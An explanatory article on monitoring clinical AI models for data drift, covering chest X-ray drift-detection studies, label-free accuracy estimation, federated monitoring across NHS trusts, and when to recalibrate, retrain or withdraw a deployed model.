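*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The model, a DenseNet-121, was pretrained on labelled X-rays from Boston, so it was not a foundation model. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 local scans to detect 14 findings, using labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports.

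The team built three monitors, all using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the same test as in the Toronto study. One compared the model's 14 outputs. Another compared 512-number embeddings from an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. The third combined the two. In the pandemic analysis, they compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier one.

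The average AUROC across the findings barely changed during the first wave. The combined monitor raised delayed alarms when COVID-19 arrived and when the wave ended. These alarms were correct, since the X-rays showed a pattern of lung damage that had been uncommon before 2020 and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

The stable AUROC is weaker evidence that the shift was harmless. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and an average over many findings can hide changes in opposite directions. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients between two hospital sites, aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

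An alarm can also show that a hospital's accuracy checks are out of date. Suppose a hospital checks its model every month on 90 men and 10 women, a mix that matched its patients when the checks began. If 8% of the model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women, the check gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients later become 90% women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%.

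Detection depended heavily on sample size. To simulate a change in patients, the team replaced part of the recent sample with X-rays from one group of patients. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, they had to replace 40% with X-rays of men before the p-value fell below 0.05. With 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1. Trillium's dataset grew by about 130 X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month. A hospital that takes 20 a day would need more than six months.

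The monitors were also more sensitive to increases in some patient groups than in others. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients aged 65 or over it took 30%. Kore and colleagues see a possible inequity, but much of the difference comes from how they built the samples. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, to 11%. Older patients already made up 62%, so replacing 30% raised their share only to 73%. Initial share doesn't explain every difference, since the monitors detected an increase in inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than one in outpatients (19%).

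### Worse for one finding, better for another

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) followed 90,581 chest X-ray studies at Massachusetts General Hospital through the same period. Their classifier was another DenseNet-121, but they used the foundation model MedImageInsight to compute the embeddings for monitoring. Their drift score combines these embeddings with the classifier's outputs and the information stored with each image, such as the direction of the X-ray beam.

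The score measures how far the latest 30 days of data differ from a reference period. A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the size of the sample, so with thousands of X-rays even a trivial difference can trigger an alarm. When Merkow and colleagues ran Kore's method on their own data, it raised frequent alarms even though the data had not shifted substantially.

The drift score rose sharply in mid-March 2020 and stayed high. The model's AUROC for detecting an enlarged heart was within its normal range in 71% of the 30-day windows when the score was low, but in only 5% when it was high, because the model had become worse. For lung opacity, the share fell from 83% to 10% because the model had improved. Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance.

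The problem with enlarged hearts may have come from a change in how the X-rays were taken. According to the image metadata, the share taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%, and hearts look larger in these images. A hospital could check for such a change directly.

The study's 713 windows overlap so much that they amount to only about 24 separate months, and almost all the high scores come from one event. The study therefore can't show how often a high score would mean harm after a different event, such as a scanner replacement.

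### A change that cannot alter a prediction

With real X-rays, researchers can't choose whether a shift is harmful. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed one that could not be. They used two public DenseNet-121 classifiers, which again are not foundation models. Each represents an X-ray by an embedding h of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer turns this into outputs for five findings:

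z = Wh + b

Here W is a 5-by-1,024 matrix of weights and b is a list of five constants. Another formula then turns each output into a probability.

Consider a tiny model with an embedding of two numbers and one output, z = 3h₁ + 4h₂. Adding 4 to h₁ and subtracting 3 from h₂ changes z by 12 − 12 = 0. The embedding has moved, but the prediction is the same, whatever the patient's original values were. The changes δ for which Wδ = 0 form the null space of W, and for any of them

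W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

The null space has as many dimensions as the embedding has numbers, minus the number of independent outputs. For Badea's five findings, that is 1,024 − 5 = 1,019. To find a harmless change, the team took a direction v and removed the part that affects the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wv

In the tiny model, v = (1, 0) gives (0.64, −0.48), which is a multiple of (4, −3).

Badea and colleagues added the same harmless change to every X-ray's embedding, testing three sizes on each of the two models. In the strictest version, they preserved all 18 outputs of the released models. This still left 1,013 dimensions free to vary, because seven of those outputs were effectively switched off. A monitor on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six cases, while a monitor on the five outputs did not raise any.

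The first result is more informative than the second, because the changes were no larger than those that distorted images produced. The second was certain in advance, because the outputs were identical before and after the change. A hospital could get a statistically correct alarm from its embeddings even when every prediction was unchanged.

The embedding monitor used only the 64 directions in which the embeddings varied most, so it too could miss changes. A change outside those directions triggered no alarm in any of six tests.

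### Thirty kinds of distorted image

Badea and colleagues next distorted 2,000 X-rays in ten ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness, each at three strengths. They also ran a follow-up with two other networks, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS, both already pretrained on everyday photographs. They did no further pretraining, froze the weights and fitted linear probes. The table combines the alarm counts for both models in each pair.

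| Test | DenseNets: embeddings | DenseNets: outputs | Follow-up: embeddings | Follow-up: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless change to embeddings | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Distorted images | 58 of 60 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | 57 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Outputs shifted by a fixed amount | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Unaltered images | 3 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

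In the third row, the team changed the embeddings just enough to shift every output. The follow-up's embedding monitor missed all six changes, so monitoring embeddings is not simply a more sensitive way of monitoring outputs.

Each test used 200 X-rays per sample, far fewer than Kore's 4,000. Small samples were probably enough because a distortion alters every image, whereas a change in the mix of patients leaves most images as they were.

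The team then tested which signals could predict harm, defined mainly as a rise in the Brier score. For each signal, they fitted a simple formula relating it to harm, using nine kinds of distortion and one DenseNet. They then applied the formula to the tenth kind with the other DenseNet. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the error from always guessing the average harm, so values below 1 are better than that guess.

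| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average predicted probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on predicted probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in average embedding | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on embeddings | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Forecasts of the change in Brier score based on the shift in average probability had an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for guessing. The undistorted Brier score was 0.056, so even the best signal's average error was about an eighth of that. For AUROC and F1, the same signal did worse than guessing and the embeddings did best, but the team added this comparison after the main analysis.

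Some of the success with the Brier score comes from the arithmetic. Suppose a model's average prediction equals the true frequency of disease, and a distortion adds d to every predicted probability p. The Brier score, the average of (p − y)², then rises by

d² + 2d × average(p − y) = d²

because the average of p − y is zero. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.01. Ranking does not change at all, so the same shift has no effect on AUROC.

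This relationship holds because the patients stayed the same, so any change in the predictions came from the distortion. In a real hospital, the average prediction also rises when more patients are ill, so a model that responded correctly to an outbreak would look as if it had been harmed.

The two DenseNets were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714 against the protocol's minimum of 0.75. The protocol had no plan for both failing, so Badea and colleagues kept them and narrowed their claims. The algebra holds for a model of any quality, but the forecasts of harm might differ with better models. Both follow-up networks passed 0.75 and reproduced the results for the harmless changes. With these networks, however, the embedding signals also forecast the Brier score better than guessing, though the output signals still did best.

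Synthetic distortions may also be poor substitutes for new equipment, so a hospital shouldn't assume that blurring its images shows what a new scanner would do. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) generated versions of chest X-rays as they might look from another scanner or patient group. The resulting changes in performance correlated at 0.93 with those on real shifted data, compared with 0.30 for the best simple distortion, a change in sharpness. The rank correlation for the generated images was only 0.49, so a few large shifts probably account for much of the 0.93.

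### Foundation models and harmless movement

A linear probe for one outcome has a W with a single row. On the Stanford records model, whose embedding has 768 numbers, 767 dimensions would then have no effect on the prediction. Badea's DenseNets already had 1,024 numbers and only five outputs, so size alone does not distinguish foundation models. The embedding's contents probably matter more, because training for one task tends to discard information the task doesn't need, whereas general pretraining can preserve signs of the scanner, the hospital or the patient's sex.

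In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found that networks pretrained without labels were good at detecting subtle shifts unrelated to the diagnosis. With 250 mammogram exams, monitors on embeddings from trained networks detected at least 80% of scanner changes, while a monitor on the outputs detected 25%. On chest X-rays, the output monitor detected under 5% of changes in the share of women. The output monitor did better than the embedding monitors when the frequency of disease changed.

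An embedding monitor on a foundation model is therefore likely to raise more alarms about changes that don't affect predictions, though neither study measured this on a fine-tuned foundation model. The problem is also smaller than one would expect from the number of harmless dimensions. A random movement in Badea's DenseNet embeddings would have 99.5% of its squared length in the null space, but the typical figure for the distorted images was about 87%. Real changes to an image therefore affect predictions more than would be expected by chance.

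Whether a movement in the embeddings is harmless also depends on the task. If a hospital runs separate probes for pneumonia and heart failure on one foundation model, a movement that leaves the pneumonia probe's output unchanged may alter the heart failure probe's. The hospital has to calculate the null space for all its probes together, and recalculate it whenever it refits one.

Roschewitz and colleagues combine both kinds of monitor to identify the type of shift. After an alarm, their method estimates the new disease frequency from the model's outputs and resamples the reference images to match it. If the embeddings no longer differ, the method attributes the alarm to a change in disease frequency. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and a further test on the outputs checks whether the disease frequency changed too.

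### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital can also try to estimate accuracy directly from the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer. If the model predicts a 10% risk for a patient, its answer is "healthy" with 90% confidence. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) compared three basic methods on chest X-rays. The examples below are for a model that was right for 85% of earlier, labelled patients.

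| Method | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | New patients' average confidence is 0.87, so the estimate is 87% | The model is calibrated on the new patients |
| Average thresholded confidence | 85% of earlier patients had confidence above 0.70, and 79% of new ones do, so the estimate is 79% | The share above the cut-off still matches accuracy |
| Difference of confidences | Average confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.87, so the estimate is 81% | Accuracy falls by as much as confidence |

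Accuracy is a poor measure when few patients are ill, so Flühmann and colleagues extended the second and third methods to estimate separately how many flagged patients are ill and how many ill patients the model misses. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, and the method estimates that 60 of them are ill and that the model missed another 20. The estimated sensitivity is then 60/80, or 75%.

On data from the same source as the training data, the estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On X-rays from other sources, the error rose to 5 percentage points, which is too large for a hospital that wants to notice a drop in accuracy from 85% to 80%.

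The methods did worst when the frequency of disease changed. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and half the patients a model flags have it. If the disease rises to 20% of patients, then by Bayes' rule the share of flagged patients who have it rises to 69%. But the model still gives the same risk to the same image, so estimates based on its confidence don't fully reflect the change.

The accuracy estimates also failed when the model relied on a shortcut. The team added white bars to X-rays, mostly those showing disease, and trained a model on them. They then tested it on images where the bars were less closely linked to disease. The estimates fell along with the true accuracy but stayed too high, because the model was too confident about patients for whom the shortcut was wrong. A hospital could similarly overestimate the accuracy of a model that relies on features specific to one scanner.

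Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, try to correct a model's confidence before using it to estimate performance. Models trained on few cases of a disease tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so their method, MOVAL, adjusts each class separately using labelled data from the source site. It also combines several measures of confidence. They report a 43% lower estimation error on real-world classification tasks. Flühmann and colleagues had tried an earlier form of class-by-class adjustment on chest X-rays without clear improvement, so the gain may depend on the task or on the other parts of MOVAL. MOVAL mainly targets changes in how images are acquired, so it is unclear how well it handles changes in disease frequency.

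*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for estimating how well a model performs on tabular data, such as health records, under covariate shift. No method can detect a pure concept shift without labels.

A hospital may not need an exact estimate if it can get an alarm that responds mainly to harmful shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one called D3M. It learns a range of plausible weights for the model's last layer, draws many versions from that range, and records the largest share of patients on whom any version disagrees with the main model. It raises an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with earlier patients.

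They tested D3M on hospital records with a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model's accuracy hardly changed over the years after 2018, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, the model's accuracy fell and D3M detected the shift. On tissue patches from a new hospital, D3M detected the problem 89% of the time with 10 patches. On a small heart disease dataset, its detection rate with 50 patients was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

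D3M relies on plausible versions of the model disagreeing where the model is wrong. These versions all use the same embedding, so they could also share a shortcut and make the same mistake.

### Monitoring across two NHS trusts

Most of these methods still need more patients than a small hospital sees in a few weeks. Hospitals could monitor a model together without pooling their images, as they do in federated training. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system that processes X-rays inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a shared dashboard. They ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 past X-rays at one large NHS trust and 564 at another.

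FAMOS monitors the tools' outputs with a running total, so it doesn't have to wait for a full sample. For each finding, it first estimates the probability p that the tool will report it, given the patient's age and sex. To test whether the odds of a report have doubled, it adds

y log 2 − log(1 + p)

for each patient, where y is 1 if the tool reports the finding and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.1, a report adds 0.60 and no report subtracts 0.10. The total tends to climb once the tool reports the finding in more than about 14% of patients, and crossing a preset limit triggers an alarm. A second total tests whether the odds have halved.

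Most findings were stable. One tool triggered three alarms and the other triggered one. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, because the team tested many findings in both directions without correcting for the number of tests.

FAMOS finds unusual images using embeddings from RAD-DINO, the X-ray foundation model. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or image artefacts. The team set the threshold close to the level that the most unusual tenth of scans exceed, so the system would flag nearly 10% of any similar collection, and the number alone is not evidence of drift. But the flagged scans did help staff find image problems they could correct.

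The system also tracks whether clinicians accept the tool's results. At the second trust, the estimated agreement rate rose from about 71% in the first reading session to 83% in the tenth. The readers may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and the study had no confirmed diagnoses to show which.

FAMOS makes shared monitoring practical, but this study did not show that it solves the shortage of cases. Both trusts are large, the X-rays were historical, and the team did not combine the two sites' data in one statistical test. The second trust's image and output results were missing because the platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days. Some authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

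Hospitals should be able to combine their data without sharing images. Badea's version of MMD compares averages of 256 numbers calculated from each X-ray, so hospitals could share those averages and their patient counts. Combining data would help most in detecting a change that affects all the hospitals, such as an epidemic or a vendor's software update. If only one small hospital replaced its scanner, the others' data would make the change harder to detect.

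## Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing a deployed model

When a hospital has confirmed a drop in accuracy, it makes sense to start with the simplest repair that fits the evidence, because more demanding repairs are not always safer. In Toronto, training for too long at each update made the mortality model lose what it had learned from earlier patients, and fine-tuning MedSAM on skin photographs made it worse on breast images.

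| Response | When it fits | Evidence and labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the data feed | An input has changed units, gone missing or moved to new codes | Old and new inputs to compare, no outcomes |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks patients as well as before, but its risks are too high or too low | About 30 patients with the outcome for a rough correction, 100 for a better one |
| Refit the last layer | Ranking has worsened, but the embedding still holds the information | Roughly 64 positive cases or more |
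| Fine-tune again | Refitting the last layer is not enough | A few dozen scans at best, thousands of notes or stays in other cases |
| Continue pretraining | Records or images no longer resemble the pretraining data | Possibly 100,000 or more unlabelled patients, then labels for a new last layer |
| Withdraw | The model does more harm than good, or nobody can tell | None to suspend it, a full local test to bring it back |

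These numbers are rough guides from the studies of records, scans and notes and from the calculations below. Any repair that changes the predictions also needs a separate set of patients for testing.

Withdrawal is the last resort because the hospital loses whatever benefit the model provided. A hospital may still suspend a model before investigating a problem, since switching it off takes only minutes. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest temporary suspension for a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system. For a slow, small drift in a screening system, they consider closer monitoring and a planned recalibration sufficient.

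### Fixing the data feed

Suppose a laboratory starts reporting creatinine in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A healthy patient's result goes from 1 to 88, and a model trained on the old units will give that patient the predicted risk of someone with severe kidney failure. The hospital should convert the units back rather than recalibrate the model, because recalibration would lower the predicted risk of every patient, including those who never had the test.

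Staff can check the repair without waiting for outcomes by running stored records from before the change through the new feed and comparing the predictions with the original ones. The patients are the same, so any difference comes from the feed.

Some changes in measurement are harder to reverse, such as a software update to a mammography machine. Rotalinti and colleagues cite an evaluation of a breast-screening system in which one such update tripled the recall rate, although the AI model had not changed. Their remedy is to recalibrate the decision threshold for each software version. A clinic could do this provisionally without cancer labels by choosing the threshold at which it recalls the same share of women as before. That would return the workload to its previous level, but the clinic would still need confirmed cancers to find out whether it was recalling the right women.

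### Recalibrating for a lower death rate

Suppose a hospital where 3.6% of patients die passes its mortality model to one where 0.6% die. The odds of death are 0.036/0.964 = 0.0373 at the first hospital and 0.006/0.994 = 0.0060 at the second. The first figure is 6.19 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 6.19 is 1.82. If only the death rate differs, which is pure label shift, Bayes' rule divides every patient's odds by 6.19. That is the same as subtracting 1.82 from the log-odds:

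log( p′ / (1 − p′) ) = log( p / (1 − p) ) − 1.82

A predicted risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Dividing by 6.19 gives 0.040, or a risk of 3.9%.

| Original risk | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated risk | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 59.3% |

The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but the number of warnings can change a lot. If the second hospital acts on risks above 10%, it will now act only on patients whose original risk was above 41%.

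The subtraction fails if patients at the second hospital die less often because they are healthier in ways the model accounts for, such as being younger or having better kidney function. Their predicted risks are already low, so subtracting 1.82 corrects for the same difference twice.

The average prediction at the new hospital helps distinguish the two situations. Suppose the model was calibrated at the first hospital, and patients who died there had predicted risks 20 percentage points higher on average than survivors. Under pure label shift, the average prediction at the second hospital would be 3.0%, far above the true death rate of 0.6%. If the average is close to 0.6%, the hospital should not adjust the predictions. A safer method is to choose the constant that makes the average prediction match the observed death rate at the new hospital, whatever the reason for the difference.

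The death rates in this example are close to those of the Boston adults and Toronto children in the tests of the Stanford records model. But a model of adult deaths could be wrong about children in many ways unrelated to prevalence, and a single constant won't help much if the signs of approaching death are different. A constant can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups, as with the cardiac surgery patients in Amsterdam, who needed a larger correction than other patients.

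A slightly more flexible version fits two numbers, a and b:

log( p′ / (1 − p′) ) = a + b × log( p / (1 − p) )

A slope b below 1 makes overly extreme predictions, a common result of overfitting, less extreme, while a slope above 1 spreads out predictions that are too close together, like those of the fine-tuned intensive care networks. The AUROC still doesn't change as long as b is positive.

The hospital has to estimate these numbers from its own patients, and only 0.6% of them die. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the patient whose risk was originally 20%, accounting only for the uncertainty in the new hospital's death rate. The last column shows the margin of error for the slope, assuming an AUROC of 0.85 and roughly bell-shaped log-odds.

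| Admissions followed | Deaths | Recalibrated risk | Margin of error for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1.8% to 8.3% | ±0.55 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 2.7% to 5.5% | ±0.24 |
| 16,700 | 100 | 3.2% to 4.7% | ±0.13 |

With six deaths, a hospital can roughly correct the overall level of predicted risk but should leave the calibration slope at 1. Even this rough correction is far better than giving doctors the uncorrected risk of 20%.

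A hospital that monitors only AUROC may never realise that its model needs recalibrating. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues found in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* that performance appeared stable by AUROC while other measures showed drift.

### Refitting the last layer

If the AUROC has fallen, the hospital needs to change how the model ranks patients. The easiest way is to keep the embedding and refit the layer on top. For the Stanford records model, 64 positive cases were enough to fit a useful layer. But if the model predicts death, a hospital where few patients die could take years to record that many cases, and some of the data might be out of date by then.

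One solution is to penalise changes from the old weights instead of penalising large weights. The new cases then alter only the weights for which they provide strong evidence.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) presents ADAPT, a more cautious method for hospitals that cannot retrain often. ADAPT combines models from earlier periods with a small amount of current data to define a set of plausible future models, then chooses the model with the best worst-case performance over that set. As a simplified example, suppose the weight for a risk factor could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1.0. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from the true weight, 0.6 minimizes the worst-case loss, even if the latest small sample suggests 0.3.

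ADAPT gives up some accuracy today to protect against future drift, which is a disadvantage if the latest change turns out to be permanent. It needs only the earlier models' estimates, so the hospital doesn't have to keep or share old patient records. The team tested it on suicide risk prediction with records from Mass General Brigham, covering 2005 to 2021, and from Duke. They did not fine-tune a foundation model, but the idea should carry over to a linear probe as long as the underlying embedding stays the same.

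### Fine-tuning again: 50 minutes of walking

Some people with Parkinson's disease "freeze" while walking, meaning their feet briefly stop moving forward even though they intend to keep going. Trained raters measure this by reviewing video frame by frame. In *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units*, Yang, Carlon and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect freezing from motion sensors worn on the pelvis, lower legs and feet. They trained it with labels from the start, on data from 85 people in Leuven, Belgium, so it is not a foundation model. They also measured how much local data fine-tuning needed at six new sites.

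The main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC, where 1 is perfect agreement) between the network's and the experts' estimates of the percentage of time spent frozen. It was 0.886 in Leuven and averaged 0.562 elsewhere. Fine-tuning raised the average to 0.732, and the gains levelled off at about 50 minutes of labelled recordings. Training from scratch on local data levelled off at 0.708 with 90 minutes. For the number of freezing episodes, training from scratch needed 270 minutes to reach an ICC of 0.528, while fine-tuning reached 0.623 with 50 minutes.

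Results differ greatly between sites, which the averages don't show. The table gives the ICC for time spent frozen when both kinds of training used 50 minutes of local data.

| Dataset | Patients | Unchanged | Local training | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud | 25 | 0.481 | 0.444 | 0.761 |
| Stanford | 7 | 0.616 | 0.932 | 0.847 |
| Federal University of ABC | 35 | 0.417 | 0.676 | 0.625 |
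| Mobilise-D | 156 | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.478 |
| Twente | 21 | 0.610 | 0.961 | 0.838 |
| Xuanwu | 12 | 0.824 | 0.522 | 0.845 |

Local training did best at three of the six sites, ABC, Twente and Stanford. At ABC and Twente, patients wore a single sensor and the missing inputs were filled with zeros. The Stanford raters apparently counted long spells of shuffling as freezing, which the Leuven raters did not. The Leuven weights may therefore have been a poor starting point at all three sites. This can't be the full explanation, because fine-tuning did much better than local training at Xuanwu, where patients wore only two sensors. Some of the cohorts are also tiny. For the number of episodes, fine-tuning did best at every site except Stanford.

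Fifty minutes of training data also contained different amounts of freezing at different sites, because the team kept each site's share of freezing constant in the samples. It included about 13 minutes of freezing at Stanford but only 2 in Mobilise-D, whose patients had mild symptoms. The 50 minutes could come from five people with ten minutes each or from 50 people with one minute each. It is also not the time an expert spends on labelling, which the team did not measure.

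The later parts of the learning curves are less reliable than the plateau at 50 minutes. When a site ran out of recordings, the team carried that site's last score forward. By about 150 minutes only Radboud and Twente had data left, so the 270-minute figure for local training reflects changes at only those two sites.

At Radboud, a simpler correction might have worked better than fine-tuning. The walking test there included deliberate stops, which the original network misclassified as freezing. When the researchers simulated an expert who deleted every false alarm from trials without freezing, the ICC rose from 0.481 to 0.893, compared with 0.761 after fine-tuning. The 0.893 is an upper limit because the simulated expert made no mistakes. If staff had recorded when they told patients to stop, much of the correction could have been automatic.

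In the Stanford result, fine-tuning changed the network's definition of freezing and also produced more false alarms. A model fine-tuned on a hospital's own labels reproduces its raters' habits, so the hospital should check that it wants those habits before treating higher agreement with the raters as an improvement.

### Continuing pretraining

Continued pretraining is worth considering when the inputs have changed so much that the embedding no longer describes patients well. It requires a lot of data, and 16,000 SickKids patients were too few to improve the Stanford model measurably. It also can't add new codes to a fixed vocabulary, so a hospital that switches coding systems has to map the new codes to old ones or use a model that takes code descriptions as input.

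Changing a foundation model's weights changes its embeddings. If a hospital has fitted ten linear probes to one model, it needs to refit and test all ten after continued pretraining, or when a supplier replaces the model with a new version. Even if the new version is better, feeding its embeddings to a probe fitted to the old version's can produce meaningless risk estimates. Hospitals that rely on a cloud service should therefore insist on notice of updates and on access to the old version while they test.

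### When treatment changes the outcome

Radiotherapy for head and neck cancer can damage the salivary glands and leave patients with a permanently dry mouth. Doctors estimate the risk with models based on the radiation dose to the glands. Suppose such a model predicts a 40% risk for a typical patient, and better planning then lowers the dose so that the predicted risk falls to 20%. If 20% of patients do get a dry mouth, the inputs have shifted but the predictions are still accurate, and the model doesn't need to be recalibrated or retrained.

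Now suppose the new technique also protects a second pair of glands whose dose the model doesn't use, and only 12% of these patients get a dry mouth. This is concept shift, and recalibration would be enough if the technique protected those glands equally well in everyone. If it worked for some patients and not others, the hospital would have to add the dose to those glands as an input and refit the model.

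In this example, the treatment that changes the risk is at least partly recorded as a dose. The problem is worse when a model's own warnings lead to treatment that the model doesn't account for. Consider 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment and 900 have a 4% risk. A model estimates both risks perfectly and flags the 100 high-risk patients. Doctors treat them and prevent three quarters of the deteriorations expected in that group.

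| | Before anyone acts on the warnings | After doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 36 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
| Share of deteriorations flagged | 53% | 22% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The model has prevented 30 deteriorations, yet it looks much worse by every measure in the table. If the hospital retrains it on these outcomes, the new model will predict a 10% risk for the high-risk patients. That is below the 20% warning threshold, so it will never flag them. They will stop receiving the treatment, and 40 of them will again deteriorate. The next retraining might restore the warnings, but only after those patients have been harmed.

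Recalibration causes a milder form of the same damage. The model predicted 76 deteriorations but only 46 occurred, so adjusting the constant lowers every predicted risk. The predicted risk for high-risk patients falls from 40% to 26%, and for low-risk patients it falls from 4% to 2.2%, although the original predictions for the low-risk patients were correct.

Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of sepsis, where a model's warnings can simultaneously change patients' physiology, the tests clinicians order, and how both relate to the outcome. They consider it an open problem to determine how much each change contributes to a loss of performance.

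A hospital could estimate the untreated risk by randomly withholding some warnings, but estimating a 40% risk to within 10 percentage points would require withholding about 92. About 28 of those patients would deteriorate when treatment would have prevented it. Few ethics committees would accept this for a treatment that is known to work. The hospital could instead introduce the model one ward at a time and compare wards, or keep estimating untreated risk from outcomes before deployment, though those outcomes gradually go out of date.

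Adding the treatment as an input helps only if some similar patients went without it. Otherwise the data contain no information about what happens to untreated high-risk patients. At a minimum, the hospital should record which warnings staff saw and how they responded, because nobody can reconstruct this later.

Feedback can also make a bad model look good. If a mortality score leads doctors to limit treatment for a patient who would have recovered, the patient may die and the prediction will count as correct. Diagnostic models are less affected, since treating pneumonia doesn't change whether it was visible on the original X-ray. But if radiologists see the model's output before they write the reports that supply the labels, the labels may drift towards that output.

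### When a model is worse than none

A hospital can express the choice between keeping and withdrawing a model as a net benefit. Suppose it is willing to examine ten patients to find one who is ill, so that a 10% risk is just worth acting on. With t as that threshold,

net benefit = true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)

If a model flags 100 patients and 8 are ill, and each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a correct warning, the net benefit is 8 − 92/9 = −2.2, and the hospital would be better off with no warnings. If 15 are ill, the net benefit is 5.6. These figures compare the model with doing nothing, so the model also has to find patients whom the staff would otherwise have missed.

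One hundred flagged patients are too few to show whether the model is below the break-even point. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 100 runs from about 4% to 15%, which includes that point. Effective treatment can also make a useful model look worse. In the deterioration example, only 10 of 100 flagged patients deteriorated after treatment, so this formula would put the model at break-even even though treating those patients had prevented 30 deteriorations. A hospital should rule out this effect before it withdraws a prognostic model for giving too many false alarms.

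Hospitals can also be slow to withdraw a model. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which found that the model had poor ranking and calibration, had low sensitivity and could create a heavy burden of alerts, even though it was widely used. The paper also cites a systematic review that found the model's performance differed markedly between hospitals. A bad result at one hospital is therefore a good reason for others to test their own copy, but they may reach different decisions.

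### Who has the authority to stop it

Agyei (2026) argues in *Beyond the algorithm* that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is often unclear, and calls this gap an "accountability vacuum". The term refers to duties that nobody has clearly assigned or that nobody carries out in practice, rather than to a complete absence of law. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association has issued a brief giving doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities.

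There is some evidence that clinician oversight lapses after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model afterwards. Yesil does not name the review's authors or journal, so the finding is hard to check. Even if it is accurate, some studies may not have mentioned oversight that existed. And with only 12 studies, the true share of such projects that report ongoing oversight could plausibly be as high as about a quarter.

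Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions that a hospital should assign before it installs a model: to override it immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to declare it safe to use again. The article draws on a talk by Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of ECRI, a nonprofit that tracks problems with medical devices. Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. If a hospital requires a clinician to look at every X-ray, it can't know from that rule alone how many of the model's serious errors the clinician catches.

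A small hospital could give the first power to any clinician using the model and the second to a named doctor on duty. Using the third requires more evidence, probably including a test on local patients. These arrangements matter most at night, when the people who understand the model may be at home.

### What counts as a significant change

In a UK expert paper, Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging a drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. A sudden drift may appear within days or weeks, while a gradual one may take five to ten years. Size can mean the fall in AUROC, the rise in calibration error or the share of patients whose treatment would change. The share of patients is probably the most useful measure for a hospital, because a correct model can put many more patients over a treatment threshold just because the patients have changed, and AUROC and calibration might not reveal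 this.

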